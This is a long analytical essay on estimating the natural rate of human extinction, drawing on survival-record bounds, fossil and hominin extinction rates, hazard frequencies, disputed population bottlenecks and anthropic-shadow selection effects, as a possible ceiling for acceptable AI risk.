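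A track record is useful only for the period when humanity's ancestors were vulnerable to roughly the same things as people today, so it shouldn't be extended much further back than the genus. Humanity's ancestors have survived for about 4 billion years, which under the same formula would give a bound of 1 in 1.7 billion per year. But most of those ancestors were microbes, which could live through disasters that would kill any large animal.

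### Old hazards in a modern world

All the bounds assume that natural risks have stayed constant or fallen. If the rate has varied, a bound limits only the average rate, so it holds today only if the current rate is no higher than that average. This is plausible for most natural hazards, because humans now have better technology, are more numerous and live in more places.

However, an average over 200,000 years is very weak evidence about the risk in the past century. If a new danger had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each of the last hundred years, humanity would still have had a 37% chance of surviving them. The long record is therefore no reason to think that the risk from nuclear weapons or AI is low. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in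 a thousand would cause human extinction, then by his estimate the risk in 1962 was more than four times their loosest bound.

Some dangers are partly natural and partly man-made. A government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The most important case is disease, since a new infection can now cross the world in a day. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argued that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests, because the record may be biased and the risk changes over time. Earlier analysts had inferred from the record that such pandemics are rare. For most of the last 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered groups, and a disease that wiped out one group would usually have died out with it. Most people now live in crowded places with links to everywhere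 else.

Disease models suggest that travel could raise or lower the risk. NECSI's *Transition to extinction* describes a model in which the most aggressive strains of a pathogen normally kill their local hosts and disappear, but long-distance routes let them reach new hosts first. Past a critical number of routes, the pathogen kills the entire host population and itself. Big Think's *Increased air travel may decrease the chances of a global pandemic* covers a model with the opposite result, in which frequent travel exposes people to many related strains and leaves them partly immune to new ones. The researchers thought this might help explain why no pandemic since 1918 has been as severe. This protection depends on the new disease resembling an old one.

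Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept, citing Manheim, that modern travel could make a natural disease more dangerous. They reply that the bound still shows how much modern conditions would need to have raised the risk. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 under the loosest bound, or 870 under the strictest. More generally, if the risk from a natural hazard is now more than twice the bound, human activity must be responsible for most of it.

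That reply preserves the bound on natural risk by counting the extra risk as man-made, but it doesn't show that the extra risk is small. A multiplier of 14 is hard to dismiss when the number of people a new disease could infect has grown about a thousandfold since before farming. But to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach the most isolated communities and kill even people with rare genetic resistance, and the known cases of species dying out from disease are mainly amphibians.

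*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey of experts at a 2008 conference in Oxford, in which the median estimate for human extinction from a natural pandemic by 2100 was 0.05%. Spread over 92 years, that is about 1 in 184,000 per year. This is below the bound of 1 in 87,000 but nearly five times the strictest bound, which covers all natural causes together. Anyone who accepts both the survey figure and the strictest bound must therefore attribute almost four-fifths of this "natural" risk to the modern world.

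Ord made a similar distinction in *The Precipice*. He put the existential risk from "naturally" arising pandemics (his quotation marks) at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and listed it separately from his total for natural risk, which is also 1 in 10,000. Adding the pandemic risk to that total would roughly double a ceiling on AI risk based on his estimates. The ceiling would also rise as air travel and crowding made pandemics more dangerous, which excluding man-made risks was meant to prevent.

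## What fossils, other species and known hazards say about the rate

Humanity's survival rules out high natural extinction rates but gives little idea how low the true rate is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore checked their bounds against how often mammal species die out, how long earlier human species lasted and how often there are disasters that might kill everyone. Most of this evidence would look the same whether or not humanity had survived, so it is useful even if survivors have a biased view of their own past.

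### Mammals

Biologists usually measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). At 1 E/MSY, a species has a 1 in a million chance of dying out each year. Estimates of the natural rate for mammals vary from about 0.02 to 1.8 E/MSY, partly because researchers measure it in very different ways.

The figure of 1.8 E/MSY comes from the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky and colleagues. According to *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses* (2015), by Ceballos, Ehrlich and colleagues, Barnosky's team charted when thousands of mammal species appear in the fossil record, measured extinction rates over intervals from one year to millions of years, and averaged the rates for each length of interval. Ceballos and colleagues rounded the result up to 2 E/MSY and treated it as the highest likely baseline. They wanted to show that modern extinction rates are far above the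 natural one, and a high baseline made that harder. Earlier baselines ran from 0.1 to 1 E/MSY and came mainly from marine invertebrates, whose species probably last longer than mammal species. A low baseline would be the cautious choice for a limit on AI risk.

Gaps in the fossil record also push estimates of the extinction rate upwards. The first and last known fossils of a species rarely mark its true beginning and end, so species seem shorter-lived than they were. In *Fossil preservation and the stratigraphic ranges of taxa*, Foote and Raup (1996) worked out how to estimate both true lifespans and the chance of preservation from the observed ranges alone. The method is exact if fossils form at random and species die out at a constant rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take from this work a rate of 0.4 E/MSY for mammals of the past 66 million years.

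Foote and Raup also found that mammal species have shorter fossil ranges than bivalves such as clams, and that poor preservation does not explain the difference. They could not rule out that specialists divide mammals into species more finely, in which case some recorded extinctions are only changes of name.

A much lower figure, 0.023 E/MSY, comes from family trees that researchers build by comparing the DNA of living species. Extinct species are missing from such trees, but extinction should still affect the timing of the branches. A lineage that split off recently has had little time to die out, so if extinction is common, the tree should have a surplus of recent branches. But a recent burst of new species would produce the same surplus, and a recent slowdown would hide it. In 2020 Stilianos Louca and Matthew Pennell proved that infinitely many histories of speciation and extinction fit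 any such tree equally well.

According to *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* (2018), whale family trees suggest that new species have outnumbered extinctions over the past 12 million years, but fossils suggest the opposite. The fossils also suggest that whales were once much more diverse than they are today. *Variation in macroevolutionary dynamics among extant primates* (2022) recommends treating its tree-based differences in extinction rates as hypotheses to check against fossils.

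De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, chose data to meet the known objections in this dispute. Their simulations suggested that errors in single evolutionary trees partly cancel out across a large set. Their median estimates for different groups of plants and animals ran from 0.023 to 0.135 E/MSY, and they concluded that a typical rate may be nearer 0.1. But a 2025 review, *Can Macroevolution Inform Contemporary Extinction Risk?*, reports that fossil and tree-based rates still disagree, and that fossils remain essential for reliable extinction rates despite progress in working out when trees can be trusted. The 0.023 figure is therefore better treated as a low outlier than a best estimate.

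Newer fossil work also gives low rates. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) uses the last known fossils or sightings of all 351 mammal species known to have died out in the past 126,000 years to estimate when each one disappeared. It then fits a model in which the extinction rate can change over time. At the start of the period, the rate for all mammals was 3.9 × 10^-8 per species per year, or about one extinction every 4,200 years among some 6,000 species. The current rate is around 1,700 times higher. Human population size predicted the past extinctions with 96% accuracy, while changes in climate predicted them no better than chance.

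The starting rate may be too low, because species that vanished without leaving a known fossil are missing from the data. It is also an average across groups with very different rates. The rate for primates was about three times the average, and for elephants and their relatives it was 66 times.

| Estimate | E/MSY | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Andermann and colleagues: elephants and relatives, 126,000 years ago | 2.6 | 1 in 390,000 |
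| Barnosky and colleagues: fossil mammals | 1.8 | 1 in 560,000 |
| Foote and Raup: fossil mammals, corrected for gaps | 0.4 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Earlier fossil estimate for North American mammals, cited by Andermann and colleagues | 0.249 | 1 in 4 million |
| Andermann and colleagues: primates, 126,000 years ago | 0.12 | 1 in 8 million |
| Andermann and colleagues: all mammals, 126,000 years ago | 0.039 | 1 in 26 million |
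| De Vos and colleagues: mammals, from family trees | 0.023 | 1 in 43 million |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call the mammal extinction rates they reviewed consistent with their upper bound. The rates are consistent with the bounds based on 200,000 years of survival, 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000 per year. But Barnosky's rate is more than one and a half times the strictest headline bound, 1 in 870,000. Both figures can be right, because that bound comes from the survival of a whole genus, which can outlast many of its species. Still, the mammal rates don't independently support the strictest bound unless Barnosky's rate is too high or humans are safer than most mammals.

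### Earlier humans

Hominins, meaning modern humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, are a closer comparison. Their fossils give a median species lifespan of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the record. At a constant extinction rate μ, half of all species outlast ln 2 ÷ μ years, so the two medians correspond to yearly rates of 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Toby Ord's estimate for all natural risks together, 1 in a million per year, lies between them.

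*Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million. At the lower of the two rates, a species has a 30% chance of lasting that long, so even *Homo erectus* was not extraordinarily lucky.

However, a species can vanish from the fossil record without dying out. If a population changes enough, palaeontologists give its later members a new name, and the old species ends while its descendants live on. Populations can also merge. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) inferred that two groups of modern humans' ancestors did so. Counting such cases as extinctions overstates the rate. If half of all hominin species ended this way, the corrected rate would fall from 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 2.8 million per year.

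Modern humans probably also drove some other human species to extinction, most likely the Neanderthals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that this was an early form of man-made extinction risk. Humanity no longer faces this danger from nature, because no other human species is left to compete with. A more capable rival is also more like advanced AI than like an asteroid. Counting these extinctions as natural would therefore raise the limit on AI risk because of a danger like the one people fear from AI.

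### How often disasters happen and how often they would kill everyone

Some natural hazards leave craters, ash or lava, from which geologists can estimate how often they occur. The extinction rate from a hazard is its frequency multiplied by the chance that one such event would kill everyone. Scientists know much more about the frequencies than about the chance of total extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected these estimates:

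| Event | Average interval | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption of more than 1,000 km³, 2018 estimate | 17,000 years | 5.9 × 10^-5 |
| Eruption of the same size, 2004 estimate | 1.1 million years | 9 × 10^-7 |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 2 × 10^-6 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1.7 × 10^-7 |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years | 3 × 10^-8 |
| Supernova close enough to do harm | 100 million years | 10^-8 |
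| Gamma-ray burst aimed at the Earth | 170 million years | 6 × 10^-9 |
| Vacuum collapse | more than 1 billion years | below 10^-9 |

A flood basalt is a series of enormous lava flows. Gamma-ray bursts are jets of radiation from distant stellar explosions. Like nearby supernovae, they could strip away much of the ozone layer. Vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything in its path, is the only event in the table that would certainly kill everyone.

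The most frequent of these events is the supereruption. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) write that one eruption every 17,000 years exceeds their loosest bound of 6.9 × 10^-5 per year. This is a small mistake, because 1/17,000 is 5.9 × 10^-5, slightly below the bound, which corresponds to one event every 14,500 years. The two rates are close enough that an ordinary error in the eruption estimate could reverse their order.

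A supereruption frequency above the bound would not refute it, since most supereruptions may leave plenty of survivors. At one every 17,000 years, about twelve have occurred during the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*. If each had a one in five chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had only about a 7% chance of surviving them all. If the chance is one in a hundred, supereruptions add 5.9 × 10^-7 per year to extinction risk, which is over half of Ord's total for natural risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause human extinction.

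Smaller asteroids also add less to the extinction rate than their frequency suggests. Some researchers think a 1 km impact would not be a global catastrophe. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. The present danger is lower still, because astronomers have tracked about 95% of asteroids wider than 1 km. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Ord's figure of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that an asteroid of that size will hit Earth in the coming century. The average interval of 500,000 years between such impacts would imply a chance of 1 in 5,000, or 24 times higher.

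Flood basalts probably played a large part in three of the five biggest mass extinctions. But the lava flows can last hundreds of thousands of years, so people would have far more time to adapt than after an asteroid impact.

Mass extinctions offer another check, because they include disasters whose cause nobody has identified. The "Big Five" in the past 541 million years give a frequency of about 9 × 10^-9 per year. Counting 13 lesser events raises it to 3.3 × 10^-8, or one every 30 million years. The right number depends on how researchers define a mass extinction. Hatfield, Allen and colleagues note in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* that one common definition requires the loss of 75% of species in less than 2 million years. On magnitude alone, only three events stand out. Two of the Big Five partly reflect a shortage of new species rather than a surge in extinctions.

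A mass extinction would not necessarily include humans. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs wiped out an estimated 76% of species. If humans faced the same odds as an average species, the Big Five mass extinctions would imply an extinction rate of about 7 × 10^-9 per year. That is less than 2% of Foote and Raup's rate for mammals. Most mammal species must therefore have died out between mass extinctions, from causes such as shifting habitats and competition with other species.

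### The Toba eruption

The largest eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago at Toba, in Indonesia. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued that it caused a volcanic winter and reduced humanity to a small population. If he was right, *Homo sapiens* came close to extinction within its short history, and its survival looks more like luck.

Most later evidence counts against his view. Sediments from Lake Malawi contain Toba ash but no sign of a severe winter in East Africa, and people on the South African coast thrived before and after the eruption. In 2020 Chris Clarkson and colleagues described stone tools from Dhaba in northern India that suggest people lived there before and after the eruption. In 2024 John Kappelman and colleagues reported on a site in Ethiopia where people lived through the eruption and ate more fish as the dry seasons grew harsher.

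Other species also seem to have come through the Toba eruption well. Most great apes show no population crash around that time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. The first rise in global mammal extinctions that Andermann and colleagues detected began between 64,000 and 32,000 years ago, at least 10,000 years after Toba.

Human DNA shows that populations fell in this broad period, but by very different amounts. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* (2014) reconstructs population sizes from 14 whole genomes. Between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago, the ancestors of the Khoisan people of southern Africa declined to 74% of their peak. The ancestors of the Yoruba of West Africa fell to 31%, and those of Europeans and Asians to 9% and 8%. The small size of the groups that left Africa can explain the steepest declines without a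 volcano. Even if Toba caused part of the Khoisan decline, that population lost only about a quarter of its peak size, which is far from extinction.

The eruption could still have caused a few terrible years. In 2021 Sergey Osipov and colleagues calculated that it might have destroyed up to half the ozone over the tropics, exposing people to dangerous ultraviolet light. The Lake Malawi record averages over decades, so it could miss a brief disaster followed by a quick recovery. But a brief disaster is weak evidence that humanity nearly died out if it left little trace in other species and several human communities.

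### The disputed bottleneck 900,000 years ago

The other supposed near miss dates to around 930,000 years ago. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) used the DNA of 3,154 living people to argue that the population of their ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals at that time and stayed at that level for 117,000 years. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) had already assumed a sudden tenfold drop and dated it to 980,000 years ago, but that drop left a population of about 10,000.

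The 2023 result depends on FitCoal, a method that uses the site frequency spectrum: the number of genetic variants that appear in just one of the sampled genomes, the number that appear in two, and so on. A population crash changes these counts because it removes variants and makes people more closely related.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, thought the crash was probably a statistical artefact. The original analysis had found it in African populations but not in others. Non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so both groups had the same ancestors 900,000 years ago and should both show evidence of the crash.

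Deng and colleagues then used a program called mushi to find a history that would produce almost the same spectrum with only a mild decline. When they simulated genomes from this history, two other methods roughly recovered it, but FitCoal inferred a severe bottleneck that wasn't there. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that the bottleneck model fits the real data worse than a model without one.

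The original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested both programs against ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal's estimates matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories of the spectrum, while mushi's were off by about two orders of magnitude. When data were simulated with a bottleneck, only FitCoal recovered it. The team also found no significant difference between African and non-African populations, which would remove the strangest feature of the original result.

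This reply weakens the case against the bottleneck but does not settle the matter. A method that can find a real bottleneck may still find false ones. Mushi's failure to find the crash is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Deng and colleagues had deliberately set it to avoid abrupt changes. Its inaccuracy would matter more if it had distorted the spectra they compared.

Zhou and colleagues also cite a gap in the African fossil record at about the right time. Chris Stringer of London's Natural History Museum had drawn a different conclusion from fossils elsewhere. In the museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, he said he would expect more of a gap everywhere if the change in climate had been severe worldwide.

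Even a real population crash may have affected only some of humanity's ancestors. Cousins and colleagues point out that a divided population can leave the same genetic pattern as a single population that changes in size. Their model has a sharp bottleneck just under 1.5 million years ago, but in only one of the two ancestral populations.

The bottleneck would not imply a very high natural extinction rate even if it was real and affected everyone. If humanity's ancestors had only an even chance of surviving it, one such crisis in 2 million years would average out to an extinction rate of 1 in 4 million per year, a quarter of Ord's estimate. This calculation excludes crises that would have left nobody to study them. A group that stayed so small for 117,000 years would also be evidence that a small human population can be durable.

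### Humans as a kind of mammal

All these checks support a natural extinction rate far below the loosest survival bound, 1 in 14,000 per year. Even Barnosky's rate for mammals, a high estimate, is about a fortieth of that bound, so an AI limit set at the bound would permit about forty times the extinction risk of an ordinary mammal species. The hominin evidence and some of the mammal estimates suggest a rate near 1 in a million per year, but they cannot rule out a much lower rate for modern humans.

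Humans are probably less likely than a typical mammal species to go extinct from natural causes. A species with a small range can disappear when one forest dries out or one competitor arrives. Biologists associate large ranges, large populations and varied diets with lower extinction risk, and humans number 8.2 billion, live on every continent and eat almost anything. Earlier hominins had fewer of these advantages, so they too are a doubtful model for modern humans.

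But humans also have large bodies and long generations, which sometimes go with a higher risk of extinction. The high extinction rate among elephants fits that pattern. These traits matter most when a species has few members and needs to recover quickly from losses, which is no longer true of humans.

If their wide range and large numbers protect humans from most ordinary causes of extinction, the remaining natural risk comes mainly from rare disasters that affect the whole planet. The frequencies of large impacts, flood basalts and mass extinctions suggest this risk could be 10^-7 per year or less, unless supereruptions are deadlier than they appear or there is a deadly hazard we don't know about. The fossil record cannot show how much safer humans are than other mammals, because no earlier large mammal was as numerous or as widespread.

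## The argument that survivors cannot trust their own record

Only a species that has avoided extinction can study its own past. It will find no extinction in its history whether the natural rate is low or high, just as someone who interviews Russian roulette players afterwards will never meet one who lost. If this observation selection effect is strong, humanity may have survived this long through luck rather than because the natural extinction rate, μ, is low. The effect would most weaken the bounds drawn from human survival, but it could also make estimates based on craters and volcanic ash too low.

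### The age of the Earth

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not by itself show that disasters that destroy a planet or permanently sterilise it are extremely rare. Evolution took billions of years to produce observers who could study the record. If it always takes about that long, all such observers will find billions of years without such a disaster in their planet's past, however common the disasters are.

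Tegmark and Bostrom thought that human existence might not even rule out the possibility that an average part of the cosmos is sterilised once every 10,000 years. At that rate, a planet's chance of lasting 4 billion years is about e^-400,000. In a large enough universe, a few planets would still last that long, and only their inhabitants would be alive to ask about their survival. Those planets would probably be sterilised within the next few tens of thousands of years.

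To avoid this problem, Tegmark and Bostrom looked for objects whose destruction would not have harmed the Earth. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. If one had, its mass would still disturb the orbits of the other planets, and astronomers would have detected it. Planets around other stars have also survived, as have many stars more than 10 billion years old. This evidence cannot rule out vacuum collapse, which would spread at the speed of light and so reach us at the same time as the light from any distant star it destroyed.

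For vacuum collapse they used the date of the Earth's formation. If collapses happen at random, once every τ years on average, the chance that a region of space is still intact after t years is e^(-t/τ). A planet that forms late needs its region to have stayed intact for longer. Among planets with observers, the distribution of formation dates is therefore:

f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(-t/τ)

Here t is the time from the Big Bang to the planet's formation, and f(t) is the distribution of t for all habitable planets, taken from astronomical simulations. If τ is 1 billion years, a planet that forms 4 billion years later than another is about 55 times less likely to have observers. The unknown time that observers take to evolve cancels because it lowers the chances of early and late planets by the same factor.

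If collapses were frequent, nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ, the average time between such disasters, were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth or later. At 1.6 billion years the figure would be 1%, and at 1.1 billion it would be 0.1%. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen less than about once per billion years.

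The method works only for disasters that could also strike before a planet forms. If a hazard destroys existing planets one at a time, early and late planets face equally long periods of danger before observers appear, so their formation dates are no evidence about the hazard's rate. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) objected that the claim about early civilisations did not follow from the assumptions in the original *Nature* article. He withdrew the comment two days later. In their extended version, dated the same day as the withdrawal, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum collapse.

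The resulting bound, 10^-9 per year, happens to equal the stricter version of the asteroid test. But it covers only disasters that permanently end all life on a planet. It therefore leaves out most of the events that could plausibly cause natural human extinction, such as a supereruption or a disease that killed every human but left insects alive.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, introduced a simple model of disasters that people might survive. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed it further. During some past period, a disaster happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Given that people exist today, the probability that the disaster happened is:

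PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

The main example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, assumed to have an even chance of happening in a million years and to leave humanity a 10% chance of survival. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have no eruption, and their people survive. The other 500 have one, and people survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to study the rocks, only 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was one in two.

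Ćirković and his co-authors call the ratio between these two probabilities the overconfidence parameter, η:

η = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, η is 5.5. They interpret this to mean that the real probability of such an eruption is 5.5 times what people would estimate from their own past. The formula gives much larger values for deadlier events:

| Chance of surviving the disaster, Q | η when P = 0.5 | η when P = 0.01 |
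|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 500.5 | 990 |

For a rare disaster, η is close to 1/Q, so it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues recommend placing no confidence in estimates based on history. The correction is small for disasters that most people would live through.

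The anthropic shadow is the set of catastrophes that people could not find in their own past because such events would have prevented them from existing. It includes more kinds of disaster closer to the present. Because people exist now, an asteroid 100 km across cannot have hit the Earth at any time since complex animals became common. People could still exist after a smaller impact if it happened long enough ago for life to recover, which can take tens of millions of years after a mass extinction. Ćirković describes this as a broken symmetry between past and future, since human existence rules out a large catastrophe in the recent past but not in the near future.

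Survivors can learn something from their record despite the shadow. In a longer version of the model, a disaster can strike on each of N occasions. Each time, it happens with probability α and, if it does, kills everyone with probability β, so observers remain at the end with probability (1 − αβ)^N. If they find several disasters in their past, a high β becomes improbable, because they would have been unlikely to survive so many deadly events, but they learn nothing about β if they find none.

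Selection can also make the past look too dangerous. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs cleared the way for large mammals. A much smaller asteroid might have left the dinosaurs in place, and a much larger one might have killed the mammals too. Ćirković points out that any observers will find enough upheaval in their past to have produced them, even if disasters on that scale are rarer on most planets than on Earth. The model with P and Q leaves this out because it assumes that observers are most likely to exist today if no disasters occurred.

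The argument also affects the physicists' case for colliders. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that accelerators would not trigger vacuum collapse, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody would be here if those collisions had caused a collapse, so the Earth's survival is no evidence that the natural rate is low. They still accept that colliders cause far fewer dangerous collisions than nature does. An AI risk limit set at a small fraction of the natural rate, such as a thousandth, has a similar weakness, because it is reassuring only if we already know that the natural rate is low.

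### The missing craters

Ćirković and colleagues looked for the shadow in the Earth Impact Database, which lists known craters with their sizes and estimated ages. They plotted size against age and found almost no large craters in the recent part of the chart. The one clear exception was Chicxulub, from the end of the age of the dinosaurs. They presented this gap as a possible illustration of the effect rather than proof.

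Later plots of the same database gave weaker support. In *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant objected that the pattern depended heavily on two very large, old craters. After fixing several mistakes in the data, the participant found a crater in the previously empty corner of the plot. The biggest craters since Chicxulub did seem to get smaller towards the present, which the participant counted as mild evidence, but there was no visible pattern in the last 3 million years.

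An early version of these plots used a logarithmic scale for time, and another participant showed that this creates a false shadow. Suppose craters of a certain size form at random, one every 2 million years on average. About 450 would form between 1 billion and 100 million years ago, but only four or five between 10 million and 1 million years ago. A logarithmic scale gives both periods the same width, so the recent end looks empty even though the rate never changed. The 2010 chart used an ordinary time scale, so it did not have this problem.

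But chance alone could also explain a lack of recent large impacts. If asteroids 10 km across hit Earth once every 100 million years on average, the probability of none in the 66 million years since Chicxulub is 52%. Because a gap this long would appear about half the time without any selection effect, it is very weak evidence for one.

### Four models of observerhood

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked how much selection could distort the bounds they had derived from 200,000 years of human survival. They defined observerhood as the stage at which a species can collect and analyse reliable data on its own track record, for instance by dating fossils. This definition does not require consciousness, so the same correction for selection could apply to a machine whose ability to estimate a rate depended on that rate.

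The ordinary calculation uses the probability that humanity lasts for t years. The corrected one counts only lineages that become observers before they die out, and asks how probable a record of t years is among them. If T is the lineage's lifespan and S the time it takes to reach observerhood, the adjusted likelihood is:

L*(μ) = P(T > t, given that T > S)

Everything then depends on how S behaves, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried four possibilities:

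1. Observerhood takes one chance step with a constant yearly rate, θ. A single mutation that made complex language possible would be an example.
2. It takes one chance step that becomes more likely over time, perhaps because populations grow.
3. It takes several chance steps in sequence, such as advances in tools, culture and language.
4. It takes a fixed time, τ, with no role for chance.

In the first model, the adjusted likelihood is:

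L*(μ) = (1 + μ/θ) × e^(-μt) − (μ/θ) × e^(-(μ+θ)t)

If observerhood comes quickly, the likelihood reduces to the original e^(-μt), and the bounds do not change. If observerhood comes extremely slowly, the likelihood approaches (1 + μt) × e^(-μt). At the bound of 6.9 × 10^-5 per year, μt is 13.8, so the correction makes the likelihood about 15 times higher, but the likelihood falls so steeply as μ rises that a small increase in the rate cancels this. The bound rises only to 8.3 × 10^-5, or from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000 per year.

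The effect is small because the survivors of a high extinction rate would have become observers early. Suppose a species has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out each year and would take a million years on average to produce observers if it survived. Only about one such lineage in a thousand would ever produce observers. Those that did would take about 1,000 years on average, because hardly any lineage would survive long enough to take much longer. A species with a 200,000-year past can therefore reject such a high rate, even after allowing for the fact that only species with observers can examine their past.

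The second and third models allow more bias, because early observerhood is less likely when its rate starts low or several steps must all happen. Both have a parameter k, which measures how fast that rate rises in the second model and counts the steps in the third. With k = 2 and the same extinction rate of 1 in 1,000, a typical observer would still find a record of only about 2,000 years. When observerhood is extremely slow, the likelihoods for both models approach the same formula. This formula gives the bounds below for k = 3 and k = 10.

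| Assumption about observerhood | Bound at relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Bound at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.2 × 10^-5 | 6.9 × 10^-5 |
| One step, 20,000 years on average | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 7.3 × 10^-5 |
| One step, 200,000 years on average | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 8.1 × 10^-5 |
| One step, extremely slow | 1.9 × 10^-5 | 8.3 × 10^-5 |
| k = 3, extremely slow | 3.3 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |
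| k = 10, extremely slow | 7.7 × 10^-5 | 1.7 × 10^-4 |
| Fixed time of 190,000 years | 2.3 × 10^-4 | 1.4 × 10^-3 |
| Fixed time of 200,000 years | none | none |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues label the second and third rows with yearly rates of 2 × 10^-4 and 2 × 10^-5, which imply average waits of 5,000 and 50,000 years. These labels appear to be mistaken, because the bounds match waits of 20,000 and 200,000 years.

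The bounds disappear only in the fixed-time model, where the likelihood is:

L*(μ) = e^(-μ(t − τ))

A lineage must survive τ years before it can produce observers, so those years are no evidence about its extinction rate. Only the years since then count. Turchin (2022) holds in *A Pin and a Balloon* that qualified observers appeared only about 50 years ago. If they could not have appeared sooner, the usable record is 50 years long. At the 1 in 10 standard, a record that short would rule out only natural extinction rates above 4.6% per year. This threshold is several times the annual AI risk implied by Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% in a decade.

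### Could observers have come early?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed-time model because nearly all biological and cultural change involves some chance. In their example, the extinction rate is 10^-4 per year and the fixed wait is 200,000 years, and they put humanity's chance of surviving that long at 1 in 200 million. The formula gives e^-20, or about 1 in 485 million, but the difference does not affect their reasoning. Anyone who accepts the high rate must believe that humanity was extraordinarily lucky, and could ask why that luck took the form of long survival rather than rapid progress.

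At the same extinction rate, a lineage has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Observers who developed science that quickly would therefore outnumber those who took 200,000 years, unless the chance of developing it within 10,000 years was below about 1 in 180 million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that such rapid development is very unlikely, but consider it "exceptionally overconfident" to put the odds that low.

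The same objection applies to models with a large k. In the second model, k must be about 14 for a 200,000-year record to be typical at the loosest bound, 6.9 × 10^-5 per year. Among lineages that ever produced observers, fewer than one in a trillion would then do so within 10,000 years, and about 1% within 100,000 years.

Archaeology offers some evidence that the timing was flexible. Symbolic art, ornaments and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some people in Africa had advanced tools and artwork as early as 164,000 years ago. If communities of the same species could reach this stage more than 100,000 years apart, a much faster route to science seems possible.

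This evidence is indirect, because people who made ornaments were still far from being able to date fossils. Farming, which supported the first cities and writing, fits a timetable better. It began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that it depended on a stable climate. But *Homo sapiens* also lived through a warm period about 125,000 years ago without taking up farming. If people could have farmed then, observers might have appeared 100,000 years sooner. Turchin's late date for the first observers also gives the fixed-time model little support. The model requires earlier observers to have been practically impossible, and their absence from one history cannot establish that.

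### What a natural limit on AI risk would lose

If selection were as strong as the fixed-time model allows, supporters of a natural ceiling would lose their upper bounds. They could no longer say that the annual chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, or use human survival to argue that AI is more dangerous than nature. Developers would still be unable to choose the ceiling for themselves, but it would be of little use because nobody could show how high it is.

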